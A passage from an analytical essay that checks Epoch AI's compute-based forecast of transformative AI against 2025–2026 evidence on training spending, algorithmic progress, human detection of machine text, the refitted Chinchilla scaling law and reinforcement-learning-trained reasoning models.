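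The forecast date is sensitive to the threshold at every level. With fast spending growth, the 5/7 adjustment alone moves the date for an original threshold of $10^{35}$ from 2037 to 2030, as much as any of the revisions to spending or algorithms. Convergence Analysis found that multiplying the required length of text by ten moved the median from 2033 to 2057. Most of the range in the forecast therefore comes from uncertainty about the threshold, while the growth rates determine how early the date is if the threshold is low.

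### The inputs against measurements from 2025 and 2026

Epoch's faster spending forecast held up well for two years. At 196 percent growth a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $61 million in 2023 to about $530 million in 2025. The older growth rate would have given about $160 million. Epoch AI estimates in *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train* that xAI spent about $490 million training Grok 4, released in 2025. The superforecasters had expected spending to grow only slowly from $35 million, and some argued that training costs had already levelled off.

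The growth rate over a longer period is less clear. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's database to show that the cost of the most expensive known run rose about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, or by a factor of slightly more than two a year. *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a factor of 3.5 a year for training costs, while an earlier Epoch AI study found 2.4 since 2016. All three rates are well above what either group in the tournament expected.

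Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 at almost $10 billion, a rate of about $40 billion a year. That annual rate covers all the company's computing, but is only about a quarter of the model's $165 billion median limit on spending for a single training run.

The forecast of physical FLOP was also close at first. Multiplying spending growth of 196 percent by the measured improvement in chips gives 4.4 times as much compute each year, close to the factor of five in both *Trends in AI* and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Starting from $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2023, that growth gives $4.7 \times 10^{26}$ in 2025. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training compute at about $5 \times 10^{26}$, though it cautions that this relies on vague public statements from xAI. The same growth would give $2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 2026, but in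 July of that year Grok 4 was still the largest known training run.

Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 9 months in computer vision and every 8.4 months in language model pretraining. At those rates, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.5 a year in vision and 2.7 in language. These estimates don't support the guess by Epoch's staff that language would progress at two thirds of the vision rate, although the interval for the language halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

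Other estimates are higher. An Epoch AI newsletter that represents only its writer's opinion gives a best guess of a factor of ten a year for all training, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets a median of about ten from direct comparisons of models, but the individual results run from 2 to 400 and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the rate at a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

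These rates have a large effect on the date. For a threshold of $10^{32}$ FLOP and fast spending growth, replacing the model's factor of 1.8 with 2.7 moves the date from 2030 to 2029, and a factor of ten moves it to 2027. A lower factor suits the Direct Approach better because the high estimates are based on benchmark scores. The Epoch AI newsletter attributes much of the gain to better training data, including text generated by other models. Such data can raise a model's scores without bringing its writing closer to human text, as the threshold requires.

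Even the factor of 2.7 may be too high for progress after 2022. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer. Most of the rest came from the better balance of model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found with Chinchilla. The Direct Approach starts from Chinchilla's scaling law, so its threshold already includes both improvements, and developers can't gain from them again.

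The paper also finds that these gains grow with the amount of compute. According to the newsletter, the advantage of a modern Transformer over an LSTM is about 6 times at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times at $3 \times 10^{16}$. Epoch's model instead assumes that a better algorithm multiplies the value of every FLOP by the same factor at any scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this functional form misspecified, and points out that if better algorithms need more compute to be useful, progress stalls when compute stops growing. In that case, the limit on spending would also slow the algorithmic gains, and thresholds of $10^{35}$ FLOP and above would be reached later than the model predicts. However, the evidence comes from small experiments, none above $10^{18}$ FLOP.

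The model's total growth rate is closer to newer estimates than its separate inputs are. With fast spending growth, the simplified calculation multiplies effective FLOP by about eight a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a factor of ten, found by multiplying 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, then rounding down.

The non-arrival update also needs revising because it ends with a single year at $10^{25}$ FLOP. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. With algorithms improving by a factor of 2.7 a year, Grok 4's training compute equals about $4 \times 10^{27}$ effective FLOP in 2023 terms. Under Epoch's formula, a year at that level without transformative AI halves the weight on a threshold of $10^{28}$ FLOP but reduces the weight on $10^{32}$ by only about 5 percent.

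## New estimates of the human judge and the scaling law since 2024

The FLOP threshold depends on the slowdown factor and the constants of the Chinchilla scaling law, and researchers have re-estimated both. Epoch AI called the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective parameter in its model, because it had no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can tell machine text from human text. Its staff's guesses for the factor had a median of 53.

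### An estimate from a guessing game

Liu had doubts about the experiment that Barnett and Besiroglu proposed for measuring the factor, because it is hard to score the ideal judge on phrases that never appear in the corpus. He considered the calculation complicated but not impossible, since statisticians have ways to assign small probabilities to such phrases.

His alternative, in which volunteers tell two language models apart, could be a betting game. At each step, volunteers either pay a few cents of play money to see another character or stop and divide all their play money between the two answers. Liu believed that the right price per character would lead people to stop at odds of about ten to one. The game would give exact probabilities for both sources, but people might be better or worse at telling two models apart than at telling a model from a person.

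In January 2024 Liu also made a rough estimate from existing data. In "Human or Not?", an online game from early 2023, people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Messages could be at most 100 characters long, and each side usually sent four or five. His calculation has five steps:

1. Each side wrote about 20 to 40 words in a conversation, or 30 to 50 tokens.
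2. Players guessed correctly 60 to 70 percent of the time. The logarithm of those odds is 0.41 to 0.85 nats.
3. Dividing the evidence by the tokens gives 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token for a human judge.
4. If GPT-4 took $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, the Chinchilla scaling law gives it a reducible loss of 0.14 nats per token, which is what an ideal judge would gain from each token.
5. Dividing 0.14 by the human rate gives a slowdown factor of 5 to 14.

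About four fifths of the Epoch staff's distribution lies above 14. With the original scaling law, the threshold for a 5,600-token paper is $10^{38}$ FLOP for a factor of 5, $10^{35}$ FLOP for a factor of 14, and $10^{31.5}$ FLOP for a factor of 50.

The second step is questionable because the players didn't choose when to stop. Liu's conversion treats them as if they had read until they reached a set confidence level, but they had to guess when the two minutes ran out, however little evidence they had. If evidence arrives in many small pieces, a judge's score after a fixed length of text follows a bell curve whose variance is twice its mean $m$. The share of correct guesses is then

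$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{m/2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A success rate of 60 percent corresponds to an average score of 0.13 nats, and 70 percent to 0.55. With these values in place of 0.41 and 0.85, the slowdown factor comes out between 7 and 53. The top of that range is the staff's median, so the game does not show that the poll was wrong.

The game results do help explain why people are slow. By the same formula, an ideal judge would be right 92 to 97 percent of the time after 30 to 50 tokens. A judge who noticed everything but updated too cautiously would do just as well when forced to guess, because dividing a score by ten doesn't change which answer it supports. The players did far worse, so they must have missed evidence or misread it.

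Other problems affect the fourth step. The bots ran on several models, including Jurassic-2 and Cohere's, but Liu had a usable compute estimate only for GPT-4. Weaker models would have had a higher reducible loss, which would raise the factor. Players could also ask questions, which should produce more evidence per token than silent reading. Their time limit had the opposite effect.

Liu estimated that a paper-writing GPT would cost 200 years of world output, assuming a slowdown factor of 10 and a cost of $10 million for GPT-4. With Epoch's figure of $61 million for GPT-4, it would cost more than 1,000 years of output. Liu added that even if the world devoted half its output to the project and its economy grew by 2 percent a year, the project would take until 2133.

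That date assumes computing never gets cheaper and algorithms never improve. Liu's compute requirement is about $4 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP, and on the trends in Epoch's model, developers would have $10^{35}$ effective FLOP by about 2037. Liu argued only that the first artificial general intelligence would need something more than a larger GPT, such as better data, other kinds of data or a better architecture. Epoch counts such improvements as algorithmic progress in its forecast.

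### Turing tests with GPT-4 and GPT-4.5

Later Turing tests used longer conversations. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had participants talk for five minutes with either a person or a machine. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for real people and 22 percent for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

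The gap between 54 and 67 percent amounts to only about 0.06 nats of evidence over the whole conversation, if that evidence again built up in small steps. The corresponding slowdown factor depends on how much GPT-4 wrote. It would be about 120 if GPT-4 wrote 50 tokens per conversation and about 240 if it wrote 100. Both are far above Liu's range, although his calculation also relies on GPT-4's estimated compute.

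A year later, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) made the test harder for the machine. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes. The interrogators were psychology undergraduates and people from Prolific, an online panel.

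| Machine | Instructions | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, interrogators picked it over the real person nearly three times out of four. No slowdown factor can describe such judges, because even a judge slowed by a factor of 1,000 would move towards the right answer on average, and these interrogators moved away from it. Sempere had suspected that people misread some of the evidence, and here the evidence they misread outweighed the evidence they read correctly.

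The persona also raised GPT-4.5's result from 36 to 73 percent without further training. The Direct Approach uses a model's training compute to predict how long it can pass as human, and that compute was the same with and without the persona. A forecaster could calculate the factor only for a particular set of instructions, and would need the model's loss under those instructions, which the scaling law does not give.

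The ELIZA result is evidence against the assumption that one slowdown factor applies to all models. Interrogators chose ELIZA as the human about as often as GPT-4o, although its fixed rules produce text that is much further from human conversation by any reasonable measure of loss. An ideal judge would identify ELIZA much sooner, so the human judges' slowdown factor must have been much higher for ELIZA than for GPT-4o. Results also differed between groups of judges. Undergraduates chose LLaMa with the persona as the human in 45 percent of games, while Prolific participants did so in 65 percent.

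The interrogators' explanations suggest that they were mostly not judging competence. Their most common reasons concerned linguistic style (27 percent) and the flow of the conversation (23 percent), and they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games. Verdicts based on what a witness did not know were among the most accurate, since a person is more likely than a chatbot to be ignorant of something. In casual conversation, knowing too much can therefore reveal that a witness is a model. A scientist reading a paper would look for different things, so these results are weak evidence about the slowdown factor for the reference task.

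### Readers who use language models often

Experienced readers do much better than the interrogators. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid annotators to label 300 non-fiction articles as written by humans or by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, and to explain each decision. A majority vote of five annotators who often used language models for writing misclassified only one of the 300 articles, even though some had been paraphrased or "humanized" to avoid detection. The annotators had received no special training or feedback.

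Because a group vote is more reliable than one reader, each of the five would have needed to be right only about 93 percent of the time to produce that result, if they made their mistakes independently. In the small-step approximation, 93 percent accuracy requires about 4.3 nats of evidence. If the articles averaged 1,000 tokens and the models' reducible loss was the 0.14 nats that Liu calculated for GPT-4, the slowdown factor would be about 32. For 500-token articles, it would be about 16. With the original scaling law, the threshold for a paper would be $10^{32.7}$ FLOP for a factor of 32 and $10^{34.7}$ FLOP for a factor of 16.

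Both numbers are only estimates. After chatbots have learnt to predict text, companies train them further, which can give them recognisable habits that the scaling law does not cover. If those habits made the articles easier to identify, an ideal judge would also have needed less text, and the true factor would be higher. The annotators read whole articles before answering but may have decided much earlier, in which case the true factor would be lower.

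Russell and colleagues' annotators are nevertheless closer than the undergraduates to the judge in the definition of k-performance, who may be arbitrarily strong. The annotators' accuracy is hard to reconcile with the upper part of the staff's distribution, which implies that an expert might read several thousand tokens from a current model without reaching a verdict. Their accuracy also suggests that the factor falls as readers gain experience with language models. A lower factor raises the threshold, but the annotators relied heavily on particular words and phrases, which have little to do with whether a paper's science is good.

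### The corrected scaling law

In April 2024 Besiroglu, Barnett and two colleagues at Epoch published *Chinchilla Scaling*, which tests the fit that the Direct Approach had taken from DeepMind. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered it from a chart that shows each training run as a coloured point. Each point's position gave the model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the model's loss to within about 0.01 nats. They excluded five runs that had very little training text for the model's size and fitted the same formula to the remaining 240.

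Their constants differed from the published ones for two reasons. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped before it found the best values, as one of the lead researchers later confirmed. DeepMind had also rounded the data exponent $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the loss from limited data by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The early stop also explained DeepMind's implausibly narrow error ranges. Ranges that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

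The table gives the constants with the refit's standard errors in brackets. The last two rows, calculated from the constants, show how quickly the reducible loss falls with compute and what the threshold is for a 5,600-token paper with a slowdown factor of 50.

| | DeepMind, as printed | DeepMind, before rounding | Refit | Refit with the five extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
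| $A$ | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| $\alpha$ | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| $\beta$ | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |
| Reducible loss falls as | $C^{-0.154}$ | $C^{-0.155}$ | $C^{-0.178}$ | $C^{-0.196}$ |
| FLOP threshold | $10^{31.5}$ | $10^{31.2}$ | $10^{29.4}$ | $10^{28.3}$ |

The refit lowers the threshold by a factor of about 130. Undoing the rounding accounts for only 0.3 of the 2.1 orders of magnitude, and the better fit accounts for the rest. On the compute-optimal path, the reducible loss is now

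$$L - E \approx \frac{2{,}709}{C^{0.178}}$$

so doubling the length that a model can sustain takes about 49 times the compute instead of 91. The correction is larger for stricter requirements. At the medians of the staff's guesses for both length and slowdown factor, the threshold falls from $10^{35.1}$ to $10^{32.4}$ FLOP, and for an ideal judge reading one paper it falls from $10^{42.5}$ to $10^{38.9}$.

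The refit also reduces the training text needed in the paper-length example from $5 \times 10^{16}$ tokens to about $7 \times 10^{14}$, which is within Villalobos and colleagues' 90 percent interval for the stock of public text. If the stock is 300 trillion tokens, their central estimate, a developer could still reach the required loss by training a larger model, using about $3.6 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP in total. The supply of text therefore no longer rules out the example, but it still rules out the staff's median requirement, because even an infinitely large model trained on 1,000 trillion tokens would have too high a loss.

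The new constants also lower estimates of the slowdown factor. They reduce GPT-4's reducible loss from 0.14 to 0.084 nats per token, so an ideal judge would need more text to identify it, which narrows the gap between that judge and people. A forecaster who had inferred a factor of 10 from the guessing game would now infer about 6. Combining the new law with the old factor would lower the threshold for a paper from $10^{36}$ to $10^{33.3}$ FLOP, but revising both would lower it only to $10^{34.5}$.

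The same choice affects Liu's cost estimate. With the refitted constants and a slowdown factor of 10, the cost of his paper-writing model drops from 200 years of world output to about one year. If the length GPT-4 can sustain stays at his 150 words, the cost is about ten years of world output.

### How far the new constants can be trusted

The refit agrees better with DeepMind's other evidence. For a model like Chinchilla, DeepMind's published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit implies about 20, in line with DeepMind's two other methods and Chinchilla itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* later found that DeepMind's advice was robust to changes in the analysis.

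That advice is about how to divide a budget, while the Direct Approach depends on how far the loss will fall when the budget grows by many orders of magnitude. The ratio of tokens to parameters can be right even if the rate of improvement is wrong. In the refit, the standard error of $E$ is 0.03 nats per token, about twice the entire reducible loss allowed in the paper-length example. $E$ and the exponents are estimated together, so an error in where the curve levels off also affects how steeply it falls. The selection of data can matter too, since including the five runs that *Chinchilla Scaling* set aside lowers the threshold by another order of magnitude.

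Other research has found scaling-law fits similarly fragile. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 papers and finds that differences in the formula, the training set-up, the evaluation and the fitting procedure can lead to significantly different conclusions. Many papers also omit details needed to repeat the work. The survey offers researchers a checklist but identifies no procedure that guarantees a good fit.

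*Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with an alternative that links the effects of model size and data. On one set of training runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it (2.46 against 0.77). The alternative was much more accurate inside the range but only slightly more accurate far outside it (2.32). In a second test on the same collection, the error far outside the fitted range was 9.82 for the Chinchilla formula and 1.57 for the alternative. A formula can therefore fit the available runs well and still predict much larger ones poorly.

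Such tests extrapolate much less far than the Direct Approach requires. The Delphi project, cited in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), advertises scaling laws that extrapolate 300 times past the fit. Even with the refitted constants, the paper-length example requires about 80 million times the largest fixed compute budget in DeepMind's experiments.

### Convergence Analysis's runs

In May 2024 Convergence Analysis put the refitted constants into Epoch's Python notebook.

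| | DeepMind's constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Median threshold (FLOP) | $10^{36}$ | $10^{34}$ |
| Median date | 2054 | 2044 |
| Chance by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Chance by 2050 | 43% | 62% |
| Chance by 2100 | 83% | 89% |

The fall of two orders of magnitude in the median threshold is close to the result of the direct calculation. The dates are less informative because the notebook and the web model use different inputs and generate the distribution of thresholds differently. Convergence Analysis considered the web model the more faithful version of the Direct Approach. With DeepMind's constants, the web model gave a median of 2033 at the time, 21 years earlier than the notebook. Users could not edit the scaling law in the web model, so its result with the refitted constants is unknown. Epoch said it intended to update the model, but the model's published description still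 lists DeepMind's constants.

Convergence Analysis tested the slowdown factor in the web model. The default 80 percent interval was 6.6 to 433. Narrowing it to between 5 and 100 moved the median date from 2033 to 2039, and assuming people are only 2 to 5 times slower than an ideal judge moved it to 2076. Liu's range of 5 to 14 lies between those two cases. Changes that lowered the threshold had much less effect. The earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025, because the model assumes that transformative AI has not arrived yet.

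The refit makes the result depend more on that assumption. Before any update for non-arrival, the staff's guesses combined with DeepMind's constants put about 11 percent of the distribution below $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. The refitted constants raise that share to about 17 percent. Since Grok 4 did not transform the economy, the thresholds in that part of the distribution are too low, and a slowdown factor of several hundred is one likely reason.

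### From internet text to scientific papers

The refit corrects the law for DeepMind's general text, not scientific papers. According to Convergence Analysis, Epoch saw no reason the relationship would not extend to scientific writing, despite the February report's caution about other datasets.

The general form of the law seems to carry over better than its constants do. *Skaling* fitted new constants to each full set of training runs, and the Chinchilla formula then explained more than 99 percent of the variation in loss in each set. The best constants depend on the text. *Chinchilla Scaling* cites a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues, who also found that model size and data should grow roughly in proportion, but that the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality data.

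*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* offers a way to translate a scaling law from one dataset to another. When two models use the same compute but different datasets, a simple power law links their reducible losses:

$$L_{\text{papers}} - E_{\text{papers}} = c\,\left(L_{\text{web}} - E_{\text{web}}\right)^{\kappa}$$

The constant $c$ sets how large the loss on papers is, and the exponent $\kappa$ sets how quickly it falls as the loss on web text falls. If $\kappa$ is 1 and $c$ is 2, papers always have twice the reducible loss of web text, and under the refitted law the threshold rises by a factor of 49.

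An experiment with human judges could remove the uncertainty about $c$. Researchers would record how many tokens scientists need to distinguish papers by a model of known training compute from human papers. That number would already reflect how well the model writes science, so it would replace both the slowdown factor and the constant. The scientists would have to read papers in their own field, because casual conversation and general non-fiction don't give the same opportunities to find mistakes.

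The exponent would still matter, because it determines how much more compute a longer text requires. Suppose a model with Chinchilla's compute has the same reducible loss on papers as on web text, and the slowdown factor is 50. The threshold for a 5,600-token paper is then $10^{30.8}$ FLOP if $\kappa$ is 0.8, so that loss falls more slowly on papers than on web text, and $10^{28.4}$ FLOP if $\kappa$ is 1.2. Researchers could estimate $\kappa$ without human judges by measuring how the loss on papers falls across models of different sizes.

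## Tests on models that reason and write research, 2024 to 2026

These estimates all concern models that learn by predicting human text. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and other developers followed. Developers train reasoning models further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score usually depends on whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, not on whether a person would have written the same thing.

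### Reward instead of imitation

Training for correct answers makes a model's output less like human text wherever people make mistakes. Suppose people answer some kind of yes-or-no question correctly half the time, and a model trained only on their text does the same. Its answers are indistinguishable from theirs, and its reducible loss on the answer is zero. Reinforcement learning then raises its success rate to 99.9 percent, so it assigns a probability of only 0.001 to the wrong answers that people give half the time. Its reducible loss on the answer rises to 2.76 nats, and a judge who knows the answers can be more than 90 percent sure it is a machine after four correct answers in a row. By the Direct Approach's measure, the model is worse than it was before reinforcement learning, even though it now answers far more accurately than people do.

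Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledged that a model can be competent and still easy to recognise, as Go programs are. But their formula takes the reducible loss from a scaling law for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it has no term for the effect of later training.

Developers can limit how far a model drifts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, analyse a version of reinforcement learning that maximises

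$$R - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_0)$$

where $R$ is the average score, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to its earlier self, which is only indirectly a way of keeping it close to people. Some developers leave it out altogether. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did so in their experiments, in line with reports on other large training runs.

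Cheng and colleagues compared an open model, Qwen3-14B-Base, with a version they had trained further on 48,000 mathematics problems. They gave both versions 240 questions from six benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each, and used a language model to identify the strategy behind each attempt. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies, while all 16 attempts by the trained model used binary search. A judge who read several of the trained model's programs would have an extra clue that a model wrote them, even if each could pass for a human programmer's on its own.

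About 13 percent of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. These strategies were not necessarily new, because a strategy that the original model used 5 percent of the time would be missing from 44 percent of sets of 16 attempts.

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that a model already has, pretraining compute still limits what the model can do, and a scaling law for pretraining remains informative. Researchers usually test this by counting the problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, trained models typically solved more problems than the original models on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task at which the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, training raised the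 success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on the first attempt and from 34 to 51 percent within 1,024. This doesn't prove that the model gained a new ability, because Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that, in a simplified setting, training can produce either pattern just by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has.

### Compute spent while the model runs

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, but the judge sees only the finished paper. The probability that the model writes a given paper is then an average over every chain of reasoning $z$ that could have led to it:

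$$q(\text{paper}) = \sum_z q(z)\, q(\text{paper} \mid z)$$

The Chinchilla scaling law predicts the loss of a model that writes the paper straight away. It gives no way to calculate this average, so a forecaster can't convert the predicted loss into the k-performance of a model that reasons first.

Training FLOP also no longer accounts for all the compute behind a result, because a user can often get a better answer from the same model by letting it reason for longer. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compared this run-time compute with extra reinforcement learning, using two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1. A hundredfold increase in run-time compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from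 about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord concludes that this training helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer reasoning, which users must pay for every time they run the model.

The early gains took little compute because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, or 3.75 percent of the compute used for pretraining, and that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. If DeepSeek increased R1-Zero's reinforcement learning compute 10,000-fold, it would be 375 times the compute used for pretraining.

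In a newsletter reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts much of his reasoning but considers the 10,000-fold figure uncertain, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes and the slopes rest on only a few points. Epoch AI also cites Khatri and colleagues' finding that their training recipe, ScaleRL, gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as GRPO, the method DeepSeek had used. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000-fold increase to a hundredfold one, and the R1-Zero example from 375 times the pretraining compute to about 4. But Khatri and colleagues worked at a much smaller scale than OpenAI, so their result shows only that the slope depends heavily on the algorithm.

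The reply also argues that high run-time costs are temporary. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the cost. According to the newsletter, the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold each year, though benchmarks may exaggerate this fall because small models trained on a larger model's output tend to do disproportionately well on them.

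Khatri and colleagues measured the returns to reinforcement learning more systematically, with over 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solves:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, $R_0$ is the success rate before it starts, and $A$ is the ceiling. The model has made half of its possible gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. If $B$ is 1, the model has made 91 percent of that gain at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99 percent at a hundred times. When Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

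Barnett and Besiroglu had noted that power laws, the form behind the Chinchilla formula, also appear in reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues found that an S-curve gave more stable fits than a power law, and that its ceiling depended on details of the method. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Their curve can't replace the Chinchilla law in the Direct Approach because it applies to one model and one set of problems at a time, and their longest test extended it by only a factor of about three. Cheng and colleagues found that the reliability of such forecasts also varies with the training data and the subject.

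### Predicting scores from training compute

Other researchers have returned to the method that Cotra set aside in 2020, extrapolating task scores from training compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a simple formula to each of twelve benchmarks:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$Q$ is the score, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, $C$ is the training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ vary by benchmark. Each time extra compute halves the right-hand side, the score rises to its square root, for example from 50 percent to 71 percent and then to 84 percent.

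Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to training runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and used it to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The formula also extrapolated better than the usual method, which predicts the loss and then converts it into a score, so that errors in the two steps compound. The Direct Approach also has two steps, and its second, from loss to competence, rests on theory rather than a fit to actual performance. However, a formula that works for runs 6.7 times larger may not work for runs thousands of times larger, and none of the twelve benchmarks tests research.

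A second formula adds the number of attempts, $k$, that a model may make at a programming problem. Krajewski and colleagues found that extra attempts reduce failures faster for models with more training compute. A forecaster therefore can't convert run-time compute into effective training FLOP at a single fixed rate.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied the scores developers achieve after all the training that follows pretraining. They collected scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks and, for each amount of pretraining compute, estimated the score that only 2 percent of models exceed. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, this score was 54 percent on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and 56 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On four of the six benchmarks, a curve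 fitted to one period's models also fit the next period's: the share of models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. In mathematics, the best scores kept rising at the same pretraining compute.

Models with no further training already scored close to the best for their compute on MMLU-Pro, but far below it on the MATH problems. A FLOP threshold based on factual knowledge would therefore change slowly, while one based on mathematical reasoning would fall as developers improve their methods. Research requires both knowledge and reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues' results don't support a fixed threshold for writing papers, but they suggest that pretraining compute still limits part of the work.

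### What the formula gives for Grok 4

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of a model's training compute was Epoch AI's $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for Grok 4. With DeepMind's original constants, the reducible loss at that compute is 0.085 nats per token, and an ideal judge would need about 21 tokens to reach 90 percent confidence. A human judge with a slowdown factor of 53, the median of the Epoch staff's guesses, would need about 1,100 tokens (roughly 820 words, or a fifth of an average scientific paper).

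Better algorithms and the corrected scaling law both raise the estimate. The table gives Grok 4's k-performance for that judge, first at its estimated FLOP and then at its effective FLOP in 2023 terms.

| Compute counted for Grok 4 | Tokens, DeepMind's constants | Tokens, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ (no adjustment) | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| $4 \times 10^{27}$ (algorithms improve 2.7 times a year) | 1,500 | 2,900 |
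| $5 \times 10^{28}$ (algorithms improve 10 times a year) | 2,200 | 4,500 |

All of these lengths are shorter than the average paper, which has 5,600 tokens. The longest is less than a quarter of the staff's median requirement of 21,000 tokens. Using ten times the compute increases the length by only 42 percent with the original constants and 51 percent with the refitted ones.

The compute estimate for Grok 4 also includes an unknown amount of reinforcement learning, which the scaling law doesn't cover. If reinforcement learning used half of the compute, the first entry in the table would fall from 1,100 to about 990 tokens. That correction is small, but reinforcement learning could have a much larger effect on Grok 4's writing. The table describes a hypothetical model that used all of its training compute to predict text and that answers without reasoning first.

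The figure of 1,100 tokens is plausible as a prediction about detection, since Russell and colleagues' experienced readers identified whole articles by 2024 models almost without error. It is less useful as a measure of ability. By the same calculation, Chinchilla had a k-performance of about 390 tokens, so 850 times the compute increased the length of a passable text less than threefold. That increase poorly reflects the improvement between 2022 and 2025, when the best models went from answering two thirds of the MMLU exam questions to solving about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath.

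### A machine-written paper in peer review

The best-documented attempt to automate the reference task itself is The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners. In *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), Sakana AI announced what it believed was the first fully AI-generated paper to pass the same peer review as human work. Lu, Lu and colleagues gave the full account in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature* in March 2026. The system, which is built on existing language models, proposes ideas and discards those too close to published work. It then writes and runs code for machine learning experiments, keeps notes on the results and uses them to write a paper.

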